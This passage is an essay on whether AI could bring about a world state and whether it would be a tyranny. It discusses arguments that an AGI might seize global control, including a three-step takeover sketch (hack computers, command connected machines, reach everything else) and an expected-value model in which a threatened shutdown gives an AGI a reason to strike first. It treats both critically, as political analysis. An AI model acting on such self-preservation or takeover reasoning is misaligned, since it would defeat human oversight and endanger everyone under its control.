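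The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could currently support. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep racing.

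In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This is useful cooperation between two independent states. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972, and neither step gave anyone authority over both countries.

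Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it, because whoever governed the project would decide what the most powerful AI did. Forethought tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, with fixed votes weighted by country. Authoritarian governments would mostly have no vote, partly because a global democracy might be less committed to democracy than the coalition would be. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

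The countries left out might steal the project's models or attack it. Forethought therefore wants to offer them a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But if the coalition keeps that promise, it cannot enforce its decisions against them and is not a world state. If it might break the promise, they have good reason to attack while they can. A coalition could avoid this problem by including China and the other nuclear powers from the start, but each would have to accept an authority it could not leave.

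### A world government run by AI

In both of these routes, humans try to gain the monopoly and an AI system may end up with it by accident. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, expects an AI system to take it on purpose and thinks this might be humanity's best hope. He argues that people have campaigned for a world government for more than a century without success, while dangerous technologies have multiplied faster than the means to control them. He compares relying on AI to a Hail Mary pass, the long throw an American football team tries when it has no better options.

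He reasons that AGI could understand and improve itself, and would soon become strong enough to set up a world government. It would probably choose to do so to make the world more stable and its own position more secure. The first AGI would also get far ahead of the others and stop them from competing. He thinks the result could be a libertarian paradise, a totalitarian nightmare, or both.

The Center for War/Peace Studies (CWPS), which published his essay, later described the takeover in three steps in *How an AGI will get control of the world* (2025). In that account, the AGI first breaks into every computer it can reach, then uses those computers to control the physical equipment connected to them, and finally uses that equipment to reach everything else.

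To address the possibility that AGI cannot be built, Straus argues that it is either impossible or inevitable, since anything possible will happen given enough time. This is not true in general, because an event may never happen if its yearly chance keeps falling fast enough. Even if AGI were certain to arrive eventually, it might not arrive soon, and the first one might not rule the world.

His account of the motive is stronger but incomplete. An AI with almost any long-term goal has some reason to protect itself, but it may not need to rule the world to do so. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares the value an AGI expects from seizing control with the value it expects from staying peaceful. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, failure nothing, and peaceful coexistence 40. It should try to seize control only if its chance of success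 is above 40%. If it thinks there is an even chance that people will shut it down anyway, peace is worth only 20, and any chance of success above 20% is enough. Preparing to shut an AI down may thus give it a reason to move first, although good preparations would also lower its chance of success.

CWPS's second step is the weakest. A computer can open a valve or stop a train, but people still repair the valve, mine the coal and replace the chips. An AI that took over before robots could do this work would be as vulnerable to strikes as a human ruler, and workers could also cut off its electricity if they acted soon enough. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, as human rulers do, but they would then be its enforcers and could turn against it.

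Straus's argument also depends on a single AI getting far ahead, and the measured lead of a few months is weak evidence that this will happen. CWPS replies that several competing AGIs would soon be reduced to one, because each would constantly attack the others and the chances of a decisive victory would add up. This requires that one side could win permanently in a single round, while every earlier loser could recover. Otherwise the winner would still face repeated attacks.

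CWPS's *Four Pillars for Research on AGI* (2026) concludes that the United States should speed up AI research and try to give the first AGI good values. It argues that only a powerful world government could stop the race with China, and that an AGI will probably create one before humans do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an AI could end up in charge, but they see this as a reason to slow down. They think people would probably lose control if they let AI improve itself at full speed.

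An AI system could also come to rule without seizing power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe governments that hand over one decision after another because an army or economy without AI would lose to one with it. Each step saves time or money, and eventually people depend too much on the systems to turn them off. This would not require one AI to defeat the rest in a few months, but it would probably leave each country with its own systems. A world state would emerge only if those systems then merged or one overcame the others.

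An AI that ruled the world through its own machines would have solved most of the guardianship problem, because the ruler and the enforcers would be the same system. But people could not use it to preserve their own rule. Straus concedes that an AGI would probably not keep people's instructions unchanged once it began to reprogram itself, and hopes only that it might find some of their arguments persuasive.

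## Whether a world state held by AI would be a tyranny

Everyone else would have to live with how the rulers of a world state used their power, whether those rulers were people or an AI system. Morgenthau expected such a state to be a totalitarian monster, but he was thinking of a ruler who depended on soldiers and informants. Machines might let a ruler be gentler than Morgenthau feared, but also make the ruler much harder to remove.

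### Terror and unchecked power

People call a government a tyranny when it rules by terror, killing or imprisoning some of its subjects to frighten the rest. They also use the word for a government whose subjects cannot check its power, even if it uses that power mildly. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit worry most about unchecked power. In their view, a slave whose master never beats him is still unfree, because nobody could stop the master if he chose to.

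Cheap and precise enforcement could reduce terror. In the simplest model, a penalty deters in proportion to its size multiplied by the chance that the police catch the offender. If they catch one smuggler in a hundred, the fine has to be a hundred times larger to deter as much as if they caught them all. Poor information also leads rulers to punish innocent people. Suppose the police arrest 500 suspects to catch five of a town's ten rebels. A ruler who knew who the rebels were could arrest only those ten. Arrests would fall by 98%, but each rebel's chance of escape would fall from a half to zero.

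Some Chinese enforcement already works in this milder way. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the legal scholar Jon Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes the case of Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. Nobody hit him or locked him up, but he had no way to dispute the message.

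A ruler who could safely be mild might still choose to be cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the medieval poet Dante argued that a monarch who possessed the whole earth would have nothing left to desire and would therefore keep the peace. Such a monarch might want no more land, but he could still want worship or fear losing what he had.

Unchecked power also leaves the subjects dependent on luck. If each ruler has a one in ten chance of being cruel, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will be, and nobody could remove him. Lock-in would reduce this to a single gamble on the founder's goals, but later generations could never correct a bad result.

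### Kant's soulless despotism

Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he predicted that a single power ruling over all nations would become a "soulless despotism", crush the germs of goodness in people, and finally lapse into anarchy. He was criticizing a monarchy that had overruled the other nations. He considered a world republic ideal but out of reach, so he recommended a federation of free states instead. His objection therefore applies better to a world state imposed by force than to one that nations join as equals.

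AI weakens Kant's reason for expecting anarchy, because machines can apply a rule in a remote village exactly as they do in the capital. If the machines kept working, the despotism could last.

But distance can also weaken laws because they don't suit local conditions. A rule written for the whole world will make little sense in some fishing villages, and an official who lives in one may sensibly ignore breaches of it. Machines that acted on every breach would keep the rule in force but give the villagers more reason to hate it.

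Anarchy might also come later and more suddenly than Kant expected. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* argues that people lose the habits of good judgment and prudence when a government polices their every move. The argument is speculative, but it resembles Kant's worry about the germs of goodness. If it is right, the loss would matter most when the machines failed. People who had behaved well only because a machine was watching would then have to keep order themselves, perhaps without local police or courts.

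### Nowhere to flee

Foreign armies have ended some of the worst modern tyrannies, but no foreign army would exist to overthrow a tyrannical world state. The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda the same year. All three regimes had crushed most of their opponents at home.

Emigration also puts pressure on rulers. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands did, and their departure encouraged others to protest at home. A world state would not face this pressure, because its subjects would have no other country to go to.

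According to Craig's summary in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney worries that governments threaten people's survival as wars do, and that nobody could escape from a world state that became tyrannical. Suppose that each of 100 equally populous states has a 10% chance of being a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity lives under tyranny, and the other states can offer refuge. A single world state with the same 10% chance gives the same average, but if it becomes a tyranny, everyone lives under it.

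A world state would leave people no other country to flee to and no foreign army that might free them, but many would lose less than this implies. Fewer than one person in 25 lives outside the country where they were born. North Koreans already have most of these disadvantages. They can hardly leave, and no foreign army is likely to free them, because their ruler has nuclear weapons.

Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, thinks that large-scale space settlement would make a hierarchical world government more likely, although some advocates of settlement hope that colonies would provide a new place outside its control. A state that controlled the space around the Earth could dominate everyone on the ground, and hostile colonies would give people on Earth a reason to unite under one command.

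### Laws that change because people break them

Many Americans once condemned same-sex relationships and marijuana use, and the law forbade both. Penney and Schneier point out that people came to accept them before the law changed. This required a counterculture that broke the law for years and let others see the results. If the police have a 1% chance each year of catching someone, that person has about an 82% chance of going 20 years without being caught. If the yearly chance is 50%, the chance of avoiding capture for 20 years falls to about one in a million.

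Automated enforcement could also make open law-breaking less effective as a form of protest. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, the driver called the police, and her arrest started a boycott. An automated system could have taken a fine from her account and let the bus drive on, leaving protesters with much less to rally around.

Law-abiding people might also become more timid. In his book *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority all lead people to censor themselves, and that their effects add up. A world ruler could use all four, and might prefer vague rules to clear ones because people who do not know where the limit is tend to stay well away from it.

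Social progress can happen without such experiments, although Penney and Schneier say it becomes impossible if surveillance prevents them. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 largely through petitions, which were legal. Strict enforcement can even help get a bad law repealed, as President Ulysses Grant argued in 1869, because influential people start to feel its effects. But this works only if lawmakers have to care what those people think. A ruler with unchecked power could go on enforcing a law that nearly everyone had come to think was wrong.

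### Thiel on the fear of catastrophe

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir, thinks that fear of catastrophe could bring such a ruler to power. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes him suggesting at Oxford in 2023 that "perhaps we should fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon". The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes a later interview in which he said the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking about existential risk "nonstop". In First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, written with Sam Wolfe, Thiel counts AI among the existential dangers that young people understand and fear. He also warns of "the totalitarian peace and safety" that precede the biblical apocalypse.

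The political claim, that frightened people will give an authority powers they can never take back, does not depend on the theology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel sees the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as unwitting helpers of a future ruler, who would need the kind of treaties and regulators they call for. Thiel's model for this ruler is the Antichrist in a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. This Antichrist is a humanitarian who promises peace, offers each Christian church what it has always wanted, and wins the world's affection before he rules it.

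Lichtenberg objects that the theory is convenient for Thiel, because the regulators it condemns could restrict Palantir and the AI companies close to him. He adds that it ends discussion, since nobody can debate the details of a rule with someone who thinks all such rules serve the Antichrist. Thiel's interests are a good reason to examine his argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Fear of atomic war was new and intense in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international agency control atomic energy. According to Craig, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be enough. Stalin expected Americans to run the agency and would never have agreed. Fear gave both governments a reason to keep their own atomic projects. People seem willing to give their own governments more power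 when they are afraid, as many Americans did after the September 2001 attacks. So fear might do more to help a world state tighten its control than to help create one. Several of the ways to gain a monopoly also depend on one country getting far ahead in AI, and the regulation that Thiel opposes could slow that country down.

### Better than extinction

One can accept Thiel's comparison but reach the opposite conclusion. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's Failure to Establish Existential Security*, argues that the present international order does not protect humanity from extinction, because it relies on nuclear deterrence, which can fail. If an enforced world state would remove this risk, people might reasonably accept some danger of tyranny.

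How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to avoid extinction depends on how bad the tyranny would be. Suppose a century of life in freedom is worth 1, a century under tyranny is worth v, and extinction at any time in that century is worth 0. If the chance of extinction within the century without a world state is L, the world state is the better bet as long as its chance of becoming a tyranny is below L/(1 − v).

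| Life under tyranny | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny, if extinction risk is 0.1% a year | The same, if it is 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as freedom (v = 0.5) | 19% | 79% |
| No better than extinction (v = 0) | 10% | 39% |
| As bad as freedom is good (v = −1) | 5% | 20% |

The reply is therefore strong if extinction is a serious risk and life under the ruler would be bearable. But nobody knows these numbers, and the calculation covers only a century, while a locked-in tyranny might last longer. The calculation also assumes that creating the state is safe. Rousseau thought that only a revolution could establish even a league of European princes, and he feared that the league might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages. A war to disarm every other nuclear power could cause the catastrophe that the world state was supposed to prevent.

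The danger of extinction would also justify the ruler's power only while the danger lasted. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for about three centuries they stepped down. Julius Caesar had already defeated his rivals' armies when he became dictator for life in 44 BC. Like Caesar, a world ruler would face no rival army that could force him out, and he would also decide whether the emergency was over.

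### Limits that someone could enforce

A founder could try to avoid tyranny by giving the world state a narrow mandate. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) describes "minimal world federalists" in the early nuclear age who wanted a world state whose only power was a monopoly of nuclear weapons. Supporters of a world state proposed many checks and balances to prevent despotism, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

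A mandate over nuclear weapons would be easier to keep narrow than most. Deudney notes that the world's weapons material would roughly fill a high school basketball gymnasium and gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Inspectors could look for it without listening to conversations. Nuclear weapons are also poorly suited to everyday governing, such as running schools. A forced world state that only prevented nuclear war need not be totalitarian, so the tyranny warning is too strong if it covers every case.

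Bans on engineered viruses or dangerous AI would be much more intrusive than a ban on nuclear weapons. People use the same laboratories and computers for legal and illegal work, so inspectors would have to look at a great deal of ordinary life. Machines that could search every computer for forbidden software could also search for forbidden opinions. Even a world state with a mandate only over nuclear weapons could expand its powers. If it demanded the right to censor newspapers, a national government could refuse only by putting its cities at risk.

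Internal rules would give little protection. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) points out, in writing about location-tracking databases in the United States, that audit logs record misuse only after it has happened. Police officers have used such databases to stalk former partners. Some were prosecuted, which was possible because they did not control the prosecutors, but a world ruler could control everyone who read his logs.

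Many national governments have a monopoly of force within their borders and still obey courts and constitutions. One reason is that presidents and prime ministers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an unlawful order. The guardianship problem, though dangerous to rulers, therefore protects their subjects, and automated enforcement would remove much of that protection. Engineers could train the machines to refuse orders outside the mandate, but whoever controlled the training could later remove the refusals.

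Several parties could instead share the controls. In the 2016 interview with Deudney, the political theorist Luis Cabrera describes one version from Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, in which a global agency would hold part of the nuclear launch codes. Suppose five governments hold keys to a world police force, and each has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 10% chance of blocking action in a real emergency.

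| Keys needed to act | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that an emergency response fails |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |
| Any three | 6% | 1% |

This assumes that the governments decide independently and that the rules never change. But if any three governments could command all the machines, they could use them to take the other two keys. The remaining two could prevent this only with forces of their own, and then the world state would not have a monopoly on force. Requiring all five keys for every change would help if the machines themselves enforced it, but it would also let one government stop the others from correcting a dangerous mistake.

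Governments might also resist any system they did not hold a key to. Alansari-Kreger (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance Meets World Federal Government*, imagines the United Nations General Assembly ordering an AI system that would make nuclear missiles destroy themselves in their silos before anyone could launch them. He thinks every nuclear power would treat this as an act of war and that the United Nations might split in two.

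A more hopeful reply is that people would consent once they felt the benefits. Rousseau wrote that if the league of princes existed for a single day, experience would convince its members to keep it forever. The benefits of a world state could be large. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, or roughly $340 for every person alive, and much of this would be unnecessary without foreign enemies.

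But Rousseau was discussing a league whose members kept their own armies, so its survival would have been some evidence that they wanted it. The survival of a state whose subjects cannot leave or resist is very little evidence of what they want, and a ruler could use AI to produce the opinions he needed. A referendum would be better evidence, but only if someone could make the ruler accept defeat. When Chileans voted against Pinochet in 1988, other members of his military junta refused to help him overturn the result, but a world ruler whose machines obeyed only him would not need such help.

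### Restraint without a world state

Deudney wants to prevent tyranny by never creating the monopoly. He proposes a union that states would form through successive arms control steps, until none had nuclear weapons ready to use. States would count all their weapons material and greatly reduce it. Each member would keep some means of rebuilding its weapons at hardened, defended sites, which the others would monitor. If one member cheated, the others could rearm, and because rebuilding takes time, they would have a chance to settle the dispute first.

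More than one authority would have to approve any use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who broke the rules would face criminal trial, and members would have the right to withdraw. Deudney suggests that leaders might occasionally watch a nuclear explosion from as close as is safe, so that they do not forget what the weapons do.

Members could protect themselves against a tyrannical union by leaving it and rearming, but an aggressor could do the same. Craig thinks this kind of arrangement cannot work, because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. A great power will disarm only if it is sure that its rivals have disarmed too, and he believes that only a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could provide that assurance. He also expects that the United States would really run the union, and that Russia and China would therefore refuse to join. The union would then have to keep its own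 nuclear weapons under central command to defend itself, and the world would be much as it is now.

Craig's question about who would be in charge is at least as hard for his own proposal. A government that will not join a union it can leave has even less reason to join a state it cannot leave. Craig answers that the great powers would have to compromise because nuclear war threatens them all. He takes the danger of tyranny seriously, but says only that people should accept the need for a world state and think of ways to keep it from becoming tyrannical. The early supporters of a world state spent years on this problem without finding a check they could trust, even though they were planning for human enforcers, who might refuse orders.

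AI could strengthen Deudney's case. If each state could use its own machines to inspect the others, states might become nearly certain that the others had disarmed, without needing a common ruler. But Deudney also wants to slow decisions down, and automated weapons would make that harder. In the 1980s he warned that missiles were becoming so fast that governments might let machines decide whether to fire.

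AI could also undermine Deudney's view that conquest can no longer build a world state. In the 2016 interview, he said that better computing and cheap underwater drones seemed to be ending the ability of nuclear-armed submarines to hide in the oceans. States that used these technologies to check each other's disarmament would also learn where to strike.
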